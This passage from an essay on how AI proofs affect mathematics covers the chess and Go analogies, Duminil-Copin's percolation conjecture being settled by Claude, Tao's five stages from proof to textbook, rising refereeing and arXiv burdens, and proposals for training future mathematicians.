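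Dutykh replies that the human computers at Langley would have disagreed that their work had no value, since it was their profession. This is true, but it confuses the value of doing the work with the value of its results. Langley's engineers valued the numbers, and a machine that produced the same numbers faster gave them everything they wanted. The women may well have taken pride in doing the calculations, but that was not what Langley paid for. Nigam argues that many mathematicians value finding a proof as well as having it, so a machine that supplies the proof gives them only part of what they value.

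Dutykh's better answer comes from chess and Go, where machines took over what players valued, the search for the best move. Chess programs have been too strong for any human to beat since the 2000s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People kept playing, and the largest chess website passed 250 million accounts in 2026. Dutykh also cites a study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, which found that their decisions improved significantly after 2016, through moves that nobody had played before.

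The Go study is good evidence that experts can learn from a machine that is better than they are. It is weaker evidence about mathematics, for three reasons. First, the researchers judged the moves with a strong Go program, so players who learned to imitate such programs would score better. Second, the players had become professionals through years of practice, mostly before such programs existed, so they resemble the adults with calculators more than the pupils who were still learning. Third, tournament rules bar machines during play, so players still have to find every move themselves. Each game also starts from an empty board, whereas mathematicians can no longer be the first to prove a conjecture once an AI has proved it.

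Better play didn't satisfy everyone either. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and gave as one reason that AI could not be defeated.

Avigad finds the chess comparison "small comfort" because of money. Schools don't make every child play chess from kindergarten through high school, and few people can make a living tutoring it. Mathematicians have jobs partly because universities need someone to teach engineers, economists and data scientists. If those students can do their homework with AI, engineering departments may stop sending them to mathematics courses. The popularity of chess, with its quarter of a billion accounts, isn't evidence that the game could support a profession the size of mathematics.

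### What an unsolved problem is good for

The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin has described how one career benefited from a single conjecture in percolation theory, the study of how random connections join up. In an endless three-dimensional grid, each link between neighboring points is open with probability p. If p is small, water entering at one point reaches only a limited region. Above a critical value p_c, about a quarter for this grid, an endless network of open links appears. The conjecture, written θ(p_c) = 0, is that no endless network exists exactly at the critical value.

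In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (2026) recalls returning to this problem regularly without ever solving it. He met his main coauthor in the field, Vincent Tassion, because both were attempting a simpler version. With Michael Aizenman and Vladas Sidoravicius, he did answer a similar question about a model of magnets, and their work revived a method from the 1980s that he and others later used to solve many more problems. He calls such a conjecture a "lighthouse" because it guides people who never reach it.

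After ChatGPT Pro solved another well-known percolation problem in April, he expected AI to prove the conjecture before people did, and he published that prediction on 30 August. Dutykh reports that Claude produced a proof three days later, with a formal verification in Lean.

Duminil-Copin's account shows why a correct proof can still be a loss. Unlike the old factor tables, which led mathematicians to new questions, a proof settles a question they already had. If AI had proved the conjecture twenty years earlier, he and Tassion might not have met over it. But Duminil-Copin is an unusually successful mathematician looking back on failures that turned out to be useful, and many others must have spent years on a famous problem and gained little from it. Claude's proof may also give specialists something to work on, because it goes through an inequality that Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan had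 conjectured. They can study why that inequality is true and where else it helps.

Dutykh replies that applied mathematicians never depended on lighthouses. They want answers to problems from other fields, such as climate science, so an AI that solves one "brings the shore closer". Duminil-Copin agrees that AI will be a clear benefit where a solution has urgent uses, but he doubts that the same is true of a problem whose main use was to inspire people.

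### From a proof to a textbook

Tao asks what mathematicians want when they try to solve problems. "Solve as many as possible" can't be right, because it would reward wrong proofs. If the proofs must also be correct, it would reward proofs that nobody understands. After several rounds of such corrections, Tao arrives at five stages:

1. **Generation.** Someone finds a proof.
2. **Verification.** People or a proof assistant check that it is correct.
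3. **Exposition.** An author explains it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Acceptance.** Referees and other specialists absorb the result, judge its worth and start to use it.
5. **Canonicalization.** The field finds the best proof and the natural level of generality, and the result enters the textbooks.

For most of history, the first stage was so hard that the later ones could keep up. If AI speeds up only the early stages, work piles up at the next slow one. Suppose referees in a small field can handle 12 papers a month and authors send them 10. If AI raises submissions to 50, the referees fall behind by 38 papers a month. After a year, 456 papers are waiting, enough to keep the referees busy for a little over three years. Automatic checking would shorten the work on each paper, but someone would still have to decide whether the paper matters.

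The second First Proof batch shows the imbalance on a small scale. Each solution cost at most a few hundred dollars to produce, but experts in the field had to referee it for correctness and quality of writing. Tao reports that the Erdős problems website, which collects open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to check them, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so.

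Monthly submissions to arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before publication, also roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as it announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). The total can still grow under such a limit if more people submit, and it rose by 4 percent that month, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). These figures cover all of arXiv's subjects, so they don't show how much of the growth was in mathematics.

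Easy verification can also leave later work undone. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and Maryna Viazovska began a project to formalize her proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined, and the team welcomed contributions from AI companies. One of them, Math Inc., then secretly had its AI agent, Gauss, complete the formal proof. Avigad calls the formalization by itself "close to worthless", since nobody had doubted the theorem. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later projects. Gauss had relied on almost two years of the team's planning, and the team worried that nobody would want to tidy up its long, narrowly written code once the company had declared the job finished. Math Inc. agreed to share the credit and help improve the code.

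Tao finds that AI exposition, though fluent, often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new idea. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. When a person has struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. Future models may well write better, but a reader who never has to struggle may still learn less, as the pupils in Turkey with an open chatbot did.

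The last stage is the slowest and, in Tao's view, the most valuable. Whole fields have to agree on what belongs in a textbook and how to present it. AI depends on this work too, because its training data include the textbooks that people wrote over centuries.

Tao therefore wants the profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and organizing results. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This is close to Tymoczko's demand but easier to meet. Appel and Haken, for example, could explain why their list of arrangements was enough, although they could not go through the computer's cases. The rule would be hardest to keep for results that other people need. Number theorists had proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis,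 and they were unlikely to ignore a verified proof of it just because nobody could give a good talk about it.

Journals may not adopt such a rule. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), who sits on several editorial boards, sees journals moving towards judging the quality of the mathematics rather than how much each person or machine contributed. That would be fair to readers, but it would make a publication list a poor guide to what its author can do.

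### What to teach mathematicians now

Proving a good theorem used to show that someone could think like a mathematician and train others to do so. Baker argues that these abilities now have to be treated separately. Teachers and employers can no longer take a thesis or a paper as evidence of all of them.

Tao would restrict AI "quite tightly" in training, because correct homework is not the purpose of an education. The trial with 153 students on a university proof course supports him, since AI raised their homework scores but not their scores on the next exam. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) similarly advises students to set aside time to work alone even when AI is available, and to make a habit of explaining mathematics to other people.

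*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends oral exams. Students can prepare with any help they like, but they must answer on their own during the exam. After a student states a definition, the examiner asks why it is natural and what goes wrong without one of its conditions. For example, the definition of a prime number excludes 1. If it didn't, 6 could be written as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 or 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and numbers would no longer have a single factorization into primes.

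The examiner can also give the student a faulty claim to repair, such as "if n is prime, then 2ⁿ − 1 is prime". This works for 2, 3, 5 and 7 but fails for 11, because 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89. The correct version is the converse, that if 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, then n is prime. A student who can find a counterexample and the correct version has the skill to read an AI's proof critically. But oral exams take much more of the examiners' time than written ones, so they suit a graduate program better than a first-year course with 300 students.

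Other proposals extend training beyond proof. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes keeping independent problem solving and adding refereeing, teaching, exposition and exploration with AI. Most of these added skills belong to the later stages of Tao's pipeline. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) describes plans for an undergraduate summer research program in Duluth, Minnesota. When an AI suggests a conjecture, advisors and visiting mathematicians will help students judge whether it is plausible and look for better alternatives.

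Avigad wants every future mathematician to have basic competence with AI and proof assistants, just as graduate students now learn some algebra and topology whether or not they will use them. He also wants some mathematicians to build new tools, including ones that have nothing to do with language models. He is more interested in programs that search for unusual objects or for patterns in mathematical data than in the race to settle famous conjectures, which he thinks is "sucking the air out of the room".

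Duminil-Copin's story suggests a different priority. He gained his methods and collaborators from years of failing at one problem, and a student who asks an AI as soon as a problem becomes difficult would miss that. Avigad admits that it is hard to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. The two aims are compatible if students first learn to work without AI, much as Rittle-Johnson advised for calculators. But nobody has yet tested whether people trained this way become better at judging AI's mathematics, and students may find it hard to spend years on a problem that a machine might soon solve.

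Students will also choose what to learn based partly on what gets them hired. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to judge candidates by their talks, discussions and joint work as well as their papers. Avigad complains that departments have ignored the people who know the new tools best. Many of them had to publish in computer science, and mathematics departments gave them no credit for that work when hiring, so they left for AI companies.
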